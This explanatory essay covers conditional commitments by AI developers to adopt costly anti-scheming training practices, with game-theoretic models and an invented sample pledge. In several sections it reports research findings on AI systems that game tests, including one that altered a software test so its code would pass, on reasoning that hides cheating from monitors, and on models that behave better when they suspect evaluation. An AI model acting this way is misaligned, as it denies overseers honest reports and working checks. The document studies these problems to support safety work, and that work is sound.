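# Conditional commitments among AI developers to adopt costly safety practices if rivals do

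## What is a conditional safety commitment, and why would a developer make one?

A conditional safety commitment is a promise by an AI company to adopt a safety practice once a stated condition holds, usually that its rivals do the same. Such promises mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable at the time. These companies are few and compete hard, and a bad enough failure at any one of them could hurt people who never used its products.

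One such failure is scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers while appearing to comply. Some training choices may make scheming less likely, or at least easier to notice. For instance, many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or a second program can check that text (the "chain of thought") for signs of deception. This monitoring stops working once the written reasoning no longer matches the model's actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train this text to "look nice", all else equal.

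A related practice is keeping the reasoning in human language at all, and its drawback is easier to see. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a think tank study, notes that models that reason in some other form might perform about as well for less money. The study uses "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep its models readable. More generally, the capability penalty of a safety practice is whatever its adopter loses in model performance, computing, money or time.

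The company that adopts the practice bears the penalty, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from a lower chance that some AI system deceives its makers and does serious damage. So each developer has a reason to wait for the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across AI risks generally: companies have weaker reasons to pay for prevention when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the textbook name for this, a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that its own interest lies in defecting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the same phrase to explain why the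 company will not follow its own industry-wide recommendations alone. By July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading figures in American AI were coming to agree that progress might soon call for a slowdown, and that any single lab would lose too much by slowing down alone.

### What a developer gains by promising

A conditional promise leaves a developer in this position little worse off than silence would, and it may persuade rivals to act. If they refuse, the developer has no obligation and carries on as before. If they accept, it takes on the capability penalty, but so do they, so it roughly keeps its place in the market. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competing AI firms, starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that a firm may well expect a rival to press ahead if the firm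 slows down, but rivals with a shared interest in avoiding a bad outcome can end up restraining one another.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok illustrates what the condition does in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). He imagines a plain about to flood, where a dike six feet high will hold back the river and anything lower is useless. A resident might stay home because he thinks nobody else will come and his digging would be wasted, or because he thinks enough others will come to build the dike without him. Tabarrok stresses that these are different problems, since people who would never knowingly freeload on their neighbours will still refuse to dig if they expect to dig alone.

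Conditional commitments address a developer's fear of adopting costly safety practices alone. They do much less to prevent free-riding, since a developer can still hope that its competitors will commit while it does not.

Companies have other motives too. Zach Stein-Perlman, who catalogues developers' promises at AI Lab Watch, argues that announcing a good practice makes a company more likely to follow through, earns it credit, and encourages other companies to do the same. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of an economic study, quotes the point that firms may support regulation because shared constraints ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company can also make the promise just for the credit, privately expecting that the condition will never be met and that it won't have to change anything. Outsiders have no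 good way to tell such a company from a sincere one until the condition is met.

### Three forms

The simplest conditional commitment is a matching pledge, a promise to do as much as one or more named rivals do. A developer might promise not to train its models' written reasoning to look nice as long as two named competitors also refrain. It can announce this promise without anyone else signing it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends the idea to AI agents that may one day develop other AI systems or run companies, suggesting that they could commit not to build anything past a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, "so long as others do the same".

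Matching pledges to pause can fail to produce a pause even if every developer makes one. In March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race planned rallies outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its one demand was that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same (SFist, 2026). If they all agreed and "does the same" meant making the same commitment, the pause would begin at once. If it meant actually pausing, every company could keep its commitment indefinitely without pausing, because each would be waiting for the others.

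An assurance contract closes that gap by binding its signers only once a set number of them, called the participation threshold, have signed. In Tabarrok's story, the mayor calls all willing residents to the town hall and announces that work will start only if enough of them turn up to finish the dike in time. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works in a similar way, since backers pay only if the project reaches its goal. An AI version could be a contract to keep model reasoning in readable language, open to six developers, that takes effect when the fifth signs. The duties of all five would begin together, so nobody would have to go first.

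In a threshold-triggered agreement, the parties join first, and their duties begin only when some measurement crosses a set threshold. An evidence trigger is a finding about AI systems that the parties have chosen in advance to activate those duties. For example, developers might agree that all members will move to a stricter training practice once a specified test detects scheming in any member's model.

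Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a detailed scheme of this type in 2023, with dangerous capabilities as the trigger:

1. Frontier models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
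3. The other developers learn of the failure, from the developer itself, from a public notice or from a third party such as a shared auditor. They pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers analyse what went wrong, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions. The weakest relies on goodwill and public pressure. In the other three, developers agree among themselves to pause, sign up with a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or are legally required to pause. Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause, though they call this one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme.

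### Conditions about rivals and conditions about models

Coordinated pausing depends first on a model's test results and then on what other companies do in response. People often conflate these two kinds of condition, which causes much of the confusion about "conditional commitments" in AI.

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is the standard account of commitments that depend on a model's capabilities. It calls them "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person with no relevant expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would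 reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

Rivals appear nowhere in that formula. Its attraction lies elsewhere, in letting people who disagree about the danger sign the same text. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the protections next year. Someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for some testing and not much else. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had made the same argument a year earlier for the company policies that put the idea into practice. In such a policy a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and at what point it would stop. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Karnofsky helped it to develop the proposal.)

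Stein-Perlman recommends both kinds of condition, for different situations. Because people disagree about the risks, he writes, developers can make commitments that depend on dangers appearing, such as a promise to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape. Other measures would be good if every frontier lab took them, but costly and ineffective for one lab alone. For these, he recommends that a lab commit to act once it has assurance that all the others will, and explain how it could get that assurance. The explanation is the demanding part, because a lab that never says what evidence would satisfy it can honestly remain unsatisfied for years.

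An if-then commitment avoids the dispute over how large the risk is, but it doesn't reduce competitive pressure. A promise that depends on rivals doing the same does relieve that pressure, but it doesn't settle the dispute, so a developer that doubts scheming is a real danger will not care much that its competitors are also willing to act to prevent it.

The two kinds of condition also go wrong in different ways. A developer can check a condition about its own models without knowing anything about its competitors, but its tests may be misleading. Karnofsky warns that a model which seems to lack a capability may show it under different prompts or after further training, and suggests setting the trigger early to leave a margin. A condition about rivals requires knowledge of what happens inside other companies. This is hard to get for a training practice, because most of the relevant facts stay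 inside the company.

### Promises to do more, and permission to do less

A developer's commitment can depend on its rivals in two ways. In the promises described so far, the developer starts from its ordinary practice and adds safety measures if rivals do too. Anthropic's current policy contains some of these promises, which the company calls "competitor-contingent commitments". Under an escape clause, the developer starts from a stricter standard and may relax it if rivals do not keep comparable safeguards.

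METR proposed such a clause in 2023 because it feared that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, which could leave the world at greater risk. Under METR's narrow version, a developer may continue past its own safety limits only if it believes that other companies' continued work poses an unacceptably high risk, and only after it has exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own work is no longer safe. Karnofsky's sample wording from the following year is much looser. It would let a company stop keeping its commitments if some actor not bound by them came close to building more capable models, and the sentence itself does not require the company to tell anyone. Karnofsky refers readers to METR for fuller language.

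An upward promise ("We will adopt this practice if our rivals do") and an escape clause ("We will keep this practice unless our rivals drop it") require the same conduct as long as everyone knows what the rivals are doing. Usually nobody quite knows. A developer that is unsure about its rivals doesn't have to start the practice under an upward promise, but it has to continue the practice under an escape clause, provided the clause requires real evidence before the developer may relax. If the developer can invoke the clause on suspicion, the clause loses most of that advantage.

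### The five parts of a pledge

A conditional safety commitment must specify five things: the safety practice, the condition, the parties, the means of checking, and the terms of withdrawal. METR's guide to responsible scaling policies covers some of the same topics under the headings of limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It has no heading for the parties because a company can adopt such a policy alone.

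The promised practice has to be definite enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on written reasoning would be too indefinite for a pledge because it includes the qualifier "all else equal". That is sensible in a recommendation, but in a pledge it would excuse almost anything, since all else is seldom equal in a competitive market.

A developer making a conditional safety commitment must specify whether the condition concerns rivals, models or both. If it concerns rivals, the developer must also specify whether they only need to sign a commitment or must have started the safety practice.

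It is hard to specify which companies a conditional commitment must include. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined the San Francisco march, gives a fuller wording of its demand, under which each company would pause if every other major lab in the world "credibly" does the same. Somebody has to decide which labs are major. Under this wording, a single non-signatory, meaning a company that can compete at the frontier but has not joined, releases all the others from the commitment.

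The word "credibly" also implies some way of checking compliance but doesn't specify one. Alaga and Schuett suggest a protected channel for whistleblowers, or an outside body with the right to read documents, interview employees and sit in on meetings. They note that by default there is no monitoring and the scheme relies on goodwill.

The way out includes both escape clauses and the ordinary end of the obligation. SFist observed that the organisers of the March rallies were not explicit about what they wanted a pause to accomplish, so a company could not know when it could resume work. Coordinated pausing does tie the restart to safety thresholds, though someone would still have to set them. A pledge about training also needs an end point, such as a fixed term with a renewal date, or a finding that a less burdensome method catches scheming just as well.

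## Which training practices could such a pledge cover, and what do they cost?

A pledge could plausibly cover four training practices meant to reduce scheming. A developer can leave its models' written reasoning out of the grading, keep that reasoning in ordinary language, train models on an explicit rule against acting covertly, or remove the rewards that teach models to cheat. Researchers have found some evidence that each practice helps. The costs are much less clear, and rivals will want to know them before they sign up.

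### Leaving written reasoning out of the grading

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. After the model reasons its way to an answer or finishes a task, a grader, often another program, scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more common. If the grader looks only at the result, the reasoning can take any form that helps the model get there, even if it reveals cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other institutions, describes this as an opportunity for safety, because models that cheat often write something like "Let's hack" first.

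Suppose the developer deducts points whenever the model's reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Under strong pressure of this kind, their model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

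The safety practice is therefore not to grade the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning, but developers could disagree about what counts as strong or direct. Korbak and colleagues count a reward for shorter reasoning as direct pressure, and they list several indirect kinds. A developer may show the reasoning to the people who rate the model's answers, then use their ratings in training. Even training the final answers to look good may change the reasoning, because the same network produces both.

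Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the damage from two kinds of direct pressure on a model's reasoning. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to keep its reasoning short as long as its answers stayed correct. An AI judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. After 200 training steps, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. Those losses are modest, though 200 steps is a short run. In a harsher experiment, they trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a program that read its reasoning. By the end, the program caught 1.4% of the model's cheats.

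They then tried to repair both models with a further round of training that rewarded reasoning for how much it revealed about the output that followed. On the coding model, the catch rate rose to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. On the science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost score but gave up 20% of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score and gave up about 28% of the saving.

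These figures roughly estimate what informative reasoning requires, but only in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and only for one open model. The repair also makes a pledge harder to draft, because it works by rewarding the reasoning itself. A pledge never to reward reasoning would forbid the repair too.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI describe another option in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), which is to replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. In their tests, one model had to work out what another had done, and longer reasoning generally made this easier. The smaller model would have similar capability and more monitorable reasoning, but the developer would pay more for computing.

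Abstaining may also mean giving up a safety tool. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, "though far from clear", that intervening on a model's reasoning could substantially improve its alignment, and they warn that firm commitments to protect reasoning in its current form could hinder this. No frontier developer appears to have published an estimate of what it loses overall by abstaining.

A developer could keep a pledge not to grade a model's reasoning and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's most capable public model at the time, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can judge the model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on that reasoning. In ordinary conditions, most of the lost monitorability came from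 shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs, and most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at greater length. Astra is also much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at shaping its reasoning on request, for example by writing it all in lowercase. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

A developer could also break the pledge by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally given graders access to models' reasoning during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and kept its policy of avoiding the practice. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, reviewed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences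 of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood accepts that the evidence rules out a huge and obvious effect but thinks the damage could still be serious, because the graders' access could have had an effect too small for OpenAI to detect with its methods but large enough to teach a model concealment.

### Keeping the reasoning in words

Abstaining from grading helps only as long as models need to write their reasoning down. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to doing a hard maths problem on paper. A model can think only so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step. Korbak and colleagues explain that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, any sufficiently long chain of steps has to pass through these notes at some point.

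Newer designs loosen that requirement. One, called recurrent depth or a looped Transformer, runs part of the network several times before the model writes its next word, so more of the reasoning happens between words. More radical designs pass the network's internal numbers from step to step and may not need words. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or informally "neuralese".

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its reasoning visible. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, described the technique as a way to use less computing power on each prompt. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several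 experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. That limit was unwritten, and no rival had made its own restraint conditional on OpenAI's.

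It is unclear how much harm the design itself does. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. But OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

The size of the saving is just as uncertain. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) presents a hidden-reasoning method that was nearly as accurate as written reasoning on school maths and multi-step questions, and significantly faster on a single graphics processor. Results from small research systems may not carry over to a frontier model, and Kahn's article gives no figure for Astra. The uncertainty matters for pledges because, IAPS argues, the kind of coordination needed depends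 on how large the penalty is. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the IAPS study's co-authors, calls for technical research into how big the efficiency gains are likely to be. Its author is "pretty undecided" about the whole project, but guesses that written reasoning is still worth trying to preserve despite a real risk of backfiring.

One reason for doubt is that hidden reasoning may turn out to be readable. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that current research models of this type largely encode processes that people can interpret. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) cautions that a pattern researchers can see in a model's hidden states need not be what drives its answers. The second finding should weigh more for a developer deciding whether to deploy such a model now, because a monitor that relies on the wrong pattern gives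 false confidence.

A major advantage of this practice for a pledge is that someone has worked out how to define it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends a measure from Google DeepMind called opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can complete without writing anything readable. Companies would report it for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models they never release. Third parties would verify the reports, which Redwood thinks they could do through employee interviews and a whistleblowing channel, without seeing the architecture.

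### Training on a rule against covert action

The first two practices help people notice scheming. A third aims to make it rarer. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote a short set of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training then went roughly as follows:

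1. The model receives the principles together with tasks that tempt it to act covertly, and reasons about how the principles apply.
2. The developer keeps the examples that follow the principles well.
3. The model trains on those examples with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them unaided.
4. Reinforcement learning continues the process, with a grader that knows the principles.

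Across 26 kinds of test unlike those in training, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The true effect may be smaller, because the models often wrote that they suspected a test, and Schoen and colleagues showed that this suspicion itself makes covert behaviour less common.

The same difficulty has grown since. Apollo tested Astra for the system card, in a task where the model could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. (These results reflect all of Astra's training, so they don't isolate the effect of any one rule.)

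This practice also conflicts with the first one, because choosing which examples of reasoning to train on shapes the reasoning, and a strict enough ban would rule that out. The headline results of the 2025 work cover behaviour, not how much computing, delay or lost performance a rival should expect from doing the same at full scale, so there is no usable estimate of that burden yet.

### Removing the rewards for cheating

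Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model wrote that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that its code would pass. To limit reward hacking, a developer checks its training tasks for loopholes, watches for cheating during training, and fixes or drops the flawed tasks.

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also become misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares training runs in which a model learned to reward hack with runs in which it never did. Misalignment rose clearly around the time hacking began, and the runs without hacking showed no such rise. An easy remedy is to present hacking as acceptable behaviour in the training prompt, a method called inoculation prompting. Models that hacked under this prompt scored about as well on alignment as those that never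 learned to hack. Using synthetic documents to teach a model that hacking was acceptable did not protect it, even though it professed that belief under hostile questioning.

Inoculation would spare the developer from fixing its graders, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only with some contextual trigger, so ordinary tests would miss it. Flawed graders may not be the only source of trouble. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), reinforcement learning that enforced a mundane business rule to be less helpful to certain users could amplify behaviour that depended on oversight.

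OpenAI has done some of this work on Astra, a frontier model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas it improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also changed other things, including the mix of data in early training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the grading contributed. The overview gives no cost for the grading change, but the main costs are presumably staff time and the loss of useful but flawed training tasks.

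The easiest way to find loopholes is to read the model's reasoning and look for admissions. But Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers keep patching the loopholes they find this way, then over many training runs they may select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

### Which of these suit a pledge

Making a pledge conditional on rivals' actions is worthwhile only if the practice puts a developer at a real disadvantage. As with any pledge, the practice must also be clearly defined, and rivals must be able to check that it is being followed.

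Removing the rewards for cheating does badly on these tests. Developers already want to do this, because a model that fakes its test results is a worse product. They differ in how much effort they put in, and it would be hard to say how many loopholes put a developer in breach. The rule against covert action is easier to describe, but two developers could train on the same wording and get very different results. Both practices seem better suited to shared research and ordinary recommendations than to a pledge.

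Keeping reasoning in words could become the most important subject for a pledge, because developers will be more tempted to abandon it as the potential savings grow. The parties could measure opaque serial depth, but they would still have to agree on a limit. They would also have to let outsiders learn about their designs, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Anthropic's concern that architectural information carries a high risk of leaking.

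A promise not to grade a model's written reasoning is the simplest to draft today, because a developer either grades it or does not, and training code and logs would show which.

Developers could instead promise a result, such as a minimum legibility score. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, provide a ready-made scoring method that any capable model can apply, though they caution that it cannot replace stress tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that developers could report: outside access to the reasoning, its legibility, its faithfulness to what the model computes, the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitor. Each indicator has been reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google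 DeepMind, but none of the three has reported all five, and differences in their tests make comparison difficult. Until developers use similar tests, one that is bound to a score could pick the test that suits it. Davies and Bearman also observe that OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway, so publishing scores may not be enough without a promise about conduct.

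The sample pledge below is invented. It covers rewards for shorter reasoning, even though this is where a signatory would most clearly lose money, because omitting them would leave out a pressure already known to damage monitorability. It allows repairs of the kind that Anwar and colleagues tested, as well as training on a rule against covert action.

1. *Practice.* When a signatory uses reinforcement learning on a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, it computes no reward or penalty from the model's written reasoning. This includes rewards for shorter reasoning. A signatory may train a model on selected examples of reasoning if it tells the evaluators, and may reward reasoning for being more informative if the evaluators agree beforehand.
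2. *Condition.* The duties of all signatories begin 30 days after five of the six developers named below have signed. They depend on signatures alone, and on no finding about any model.
3. *Parties.* Developers A, B, C, D, E and F. Any other developer that trains a model of this capability may join on the same terms.
4. *Checking.* Each signatory admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to its staff, systems and training processes. They inspect training code and logs and publish a finding on compliance every six months. A signatory that discovers an accidental breach reports it to them within 14 days.
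5. *Withdrawal.* The pledge lapses after 12 months unless the signatories renew it. A signatory may suspend its duties, after 30 days' public notice, if the evaluators confirm that another signatory has broken the pledge and failed to correct the breach within 60 days. The signatories may end the pledge early if the evaluators agree that a less costly method detects scheming at least as well.

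## Why would "only if others do" change a developer's choice?

In an example with invented numbers, five equally matched developers each decide whether to adopt a costly anti-scheming training practice. Each developer that adopts it pays 3 units, where a unit can be any sum of money. Each adoption lowers the risk of a disaster for all five, which is worth 1 unit to every developer, including the adopter.

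A developer that adopts alone gains 1 unit and gives up 3, a net loss of 2, while each rival gains 1 and gives up nothing. If all five adopt, each gains 5 and gives up 3, so everyone is 2 units better off than if nobody had adopted. But each developer's own adoption still brings it only 1 unit for the 3 it gives up. If the other four adopt, it nets 2 by joining them and 4 by staying out. A developer that considers only its own payoff will therefore stay out whatever it expects the others to do, so five such developers all end up with 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

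Now suppose someone offers the five developers an assurance contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Signing can only help a developer. If any rival refuses, the contract never takes effect and the developer has lost nothing by signing. If the other four sign, everyone gets 2 if the developer also signs and 0 if it doesn't.

The contract leaves the cost of the practice unchanged but rules out two outcomes. A developer can no longer lose 2 by adopting alone, or collect 4 by staying out while the rest adopt. The second outcome is ruled out only because the contract requires every developer to sign. If four signatures were enough, a developer that expected its four rivals to sign would again do better by staying out.

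### When adopting pays only in company

A flat cost of 3 is unrealistic, because an adopter loses fewer customers when its rivals bear the same capability penalty. In a more realistic model, the direct cost is 0.5, and an adopter also loses 3 times the fraction of the other four developers that do not adopt.

Adopting alone is now worse than before, since the developer gains 1 and pays 3.5. But if all five adopt, each gains 5 and pays 0.5, for a payoff of 4.5. A developer that stayed out while the other four adopted would get 4, so it would rather join them. If even one of the others stays out, however, the developer would rather not adopt, since it would get 2.75 by adopting and 3 by staying out.

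This game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. "All adopt" and "none adopt" are both stable, because no developer gains by being the only one to switch. Every developer would prefer that all adopt, but doubt about the others can keep them all from adopting. With these numbers, adopting is worthwhile for a developer only if it expects more than 3.3 of its four rivals to adopt, on average. A developer that thought each rival 80% likely to adopt would expect only 3.2 to do so, and would still hold back.

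The final assumption is that a non-adopter wins business from the developers that adopt, for an extra gain of 3 times the fraction of other developers that adopt. A lone holdout now gets 7 instead of 4. Adopting pays 2.5 less than not adopting whatever the others do, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The table shows one developer's payoff under each of the three assumptions.

| Rivals that adopt | Flat cost: adopt | Flat cost: stay out | Adopters lose ground: adopt | Adopters lose ground: stay out | Holdouts also gain: adopt | Holdouts also gain: stay out |
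|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -2 | 0 | -2.5 | 0 | -2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | -1 | 1 | -0.75 | 1 | -0.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 3 | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |

An assurance contract that needs all five signatures makes signing safe in every one of these cases because no developer has to go first, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat afterwards. In the stag hunt, secretly skipping the practice would lower a signatory's payoff from 4.5 to 4, so it has no reason to cheat as long as it trusts the others. Where holdouts also gain, the same secret breach would raise its payoff from 4.5 to 7.

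That temptation can be expensive to offset. If inspectors have a one in four chance of catching a cheat who stands to gain 2.5, the penalty has to exceed 10 units, more than twice what a signatory gets from the whole agreement. (Developers that expect to deal with each other for years can supply some of that penalty themselves, by withdrawing their own cooperation.)

Nobody has measured which of these games developers are playing. Keeping models' reasoning in ordinary language looks like it could become a prisoner's dilemma, because if hidden reasoning turns out to be much cheaper, a company that switches to it while its rivals hold back can undercut them. Leaving the reasoning out of the grading may be closer to a stag hunt, since OpenAI's experiment suggests that a developer gains little by penalising talk of cheating. Rewards for shorter reasoning are the exception, because a rival that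 kept using them would have a real advantage.

### How sincere promises can deadlock

Suppose the five developers skip the contract, and each sincerely promises to adopt the practice once it has proof that the other four have done so. These promises can stall in the same way as the pause pledges demanded at the March 2026 rallies, with every company waiting for the others. One developer can't break the deadlock by adopting first, because each of the remaining four would still lack proof about three rivals. Four developers would have to adopt the practice without proof that all their rivals had before any promise took effect.

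This is a flaw in the wording, which more trust would not fix. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes the two-player version, in which both players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to matching what the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then equally consistent with their commitments. Other wordings are consistent with no outcome. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, they cannot both keep their promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

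Their remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A shop's advertisement must specify a definite price for every advertisement its rival might place. For the five developers, the equivalent promise is "we will adopt if the other four have signed this same text". All five can sign before any of them adopts anything, so the condition can be met. They could sign at one meeting, or each could leave a signed copy with a lawyer who releases all five once the last arrives.

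Signing together also weakens the bargaining position of whoever would otherwise sign last. In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues ran a laboratory game in which one buyer needed to buy land from two sellers. Sellers tended to bargain more aggressively when the buyer dealt with them in turn rather than together. Contracts that did not depend on the other seller's agreement brought more delay and made failure more likely. A two-seller game is a simplified model of an industry, but a developer that knows only its signature is missing is in much the same position as the owner of the last plot.

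### Binding oneself first

The idea that a party can gain by limiting its own choices predates these schemes. Kalai and colleagues trace it to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. In their example, a player hands the game over to an agent with an instruction that nobody can reverse, so opponents have to adjust to a choice they can no longer influence.

Whether this helps the five developers depends on which game they are in, but it can help in the stag hunt. Suppose they commit publicly and irreversibly, one after another. The fifth will adopt if the other four have. The fourth can foresee this, so it will adopt if three have, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, back to the first. This reasoning depends on each developer's confidence in the judgement of those still to come. If the other four all refuse, the first loses 2.5.

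In the prisoner's dilemma, a chain of commitments fails at the last developer, because a fifth developer that sees four irreversible commitments gains by staying out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) states that a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma. It adds that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because a party has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Most of those in use are contracts among several parties.

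A developer might instead adopt safety practices on trial and then copy whatever its rival does. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this strategy in a mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then repeat their rival's last move. Developers that skip precautions work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Over time, developers imitate the strategies that earn the most.

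Adding the copying developers changed little when the race was short and the final prize was much larger than the earnings along the way. If carelessness made a developer one and a half times as fast, careless behaviour became dominant whenever the chance of disaster was below about 78%, although everyone would have been better off being safe whenever it was above 33%. The copiers did better in long races. A developer that starts out safe gives careless rivals a lead, and in a short race it starts copying them too late to catch up. A developer that believes the decisive period of AI development will be short should therefore put more weight on getting rivals to sign an agreement before anyone moves.

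### How much can commitments achieve?

In principle, conditional commitments can lead rivals to cooperate when they otherwise would not. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce. Each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and each may hire one of two kinds of lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never the worse choice, and when both spouses do so they cooperate, even though they play only once.

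Their theorem generalises this to every game between two parties with a finite number of moves. For any outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, some set of commitment devices makes that outcome stable, and no party has to use a device if it would rather play without one. The result extends to larger groups if the others can coordinate their response to whoever deviates.

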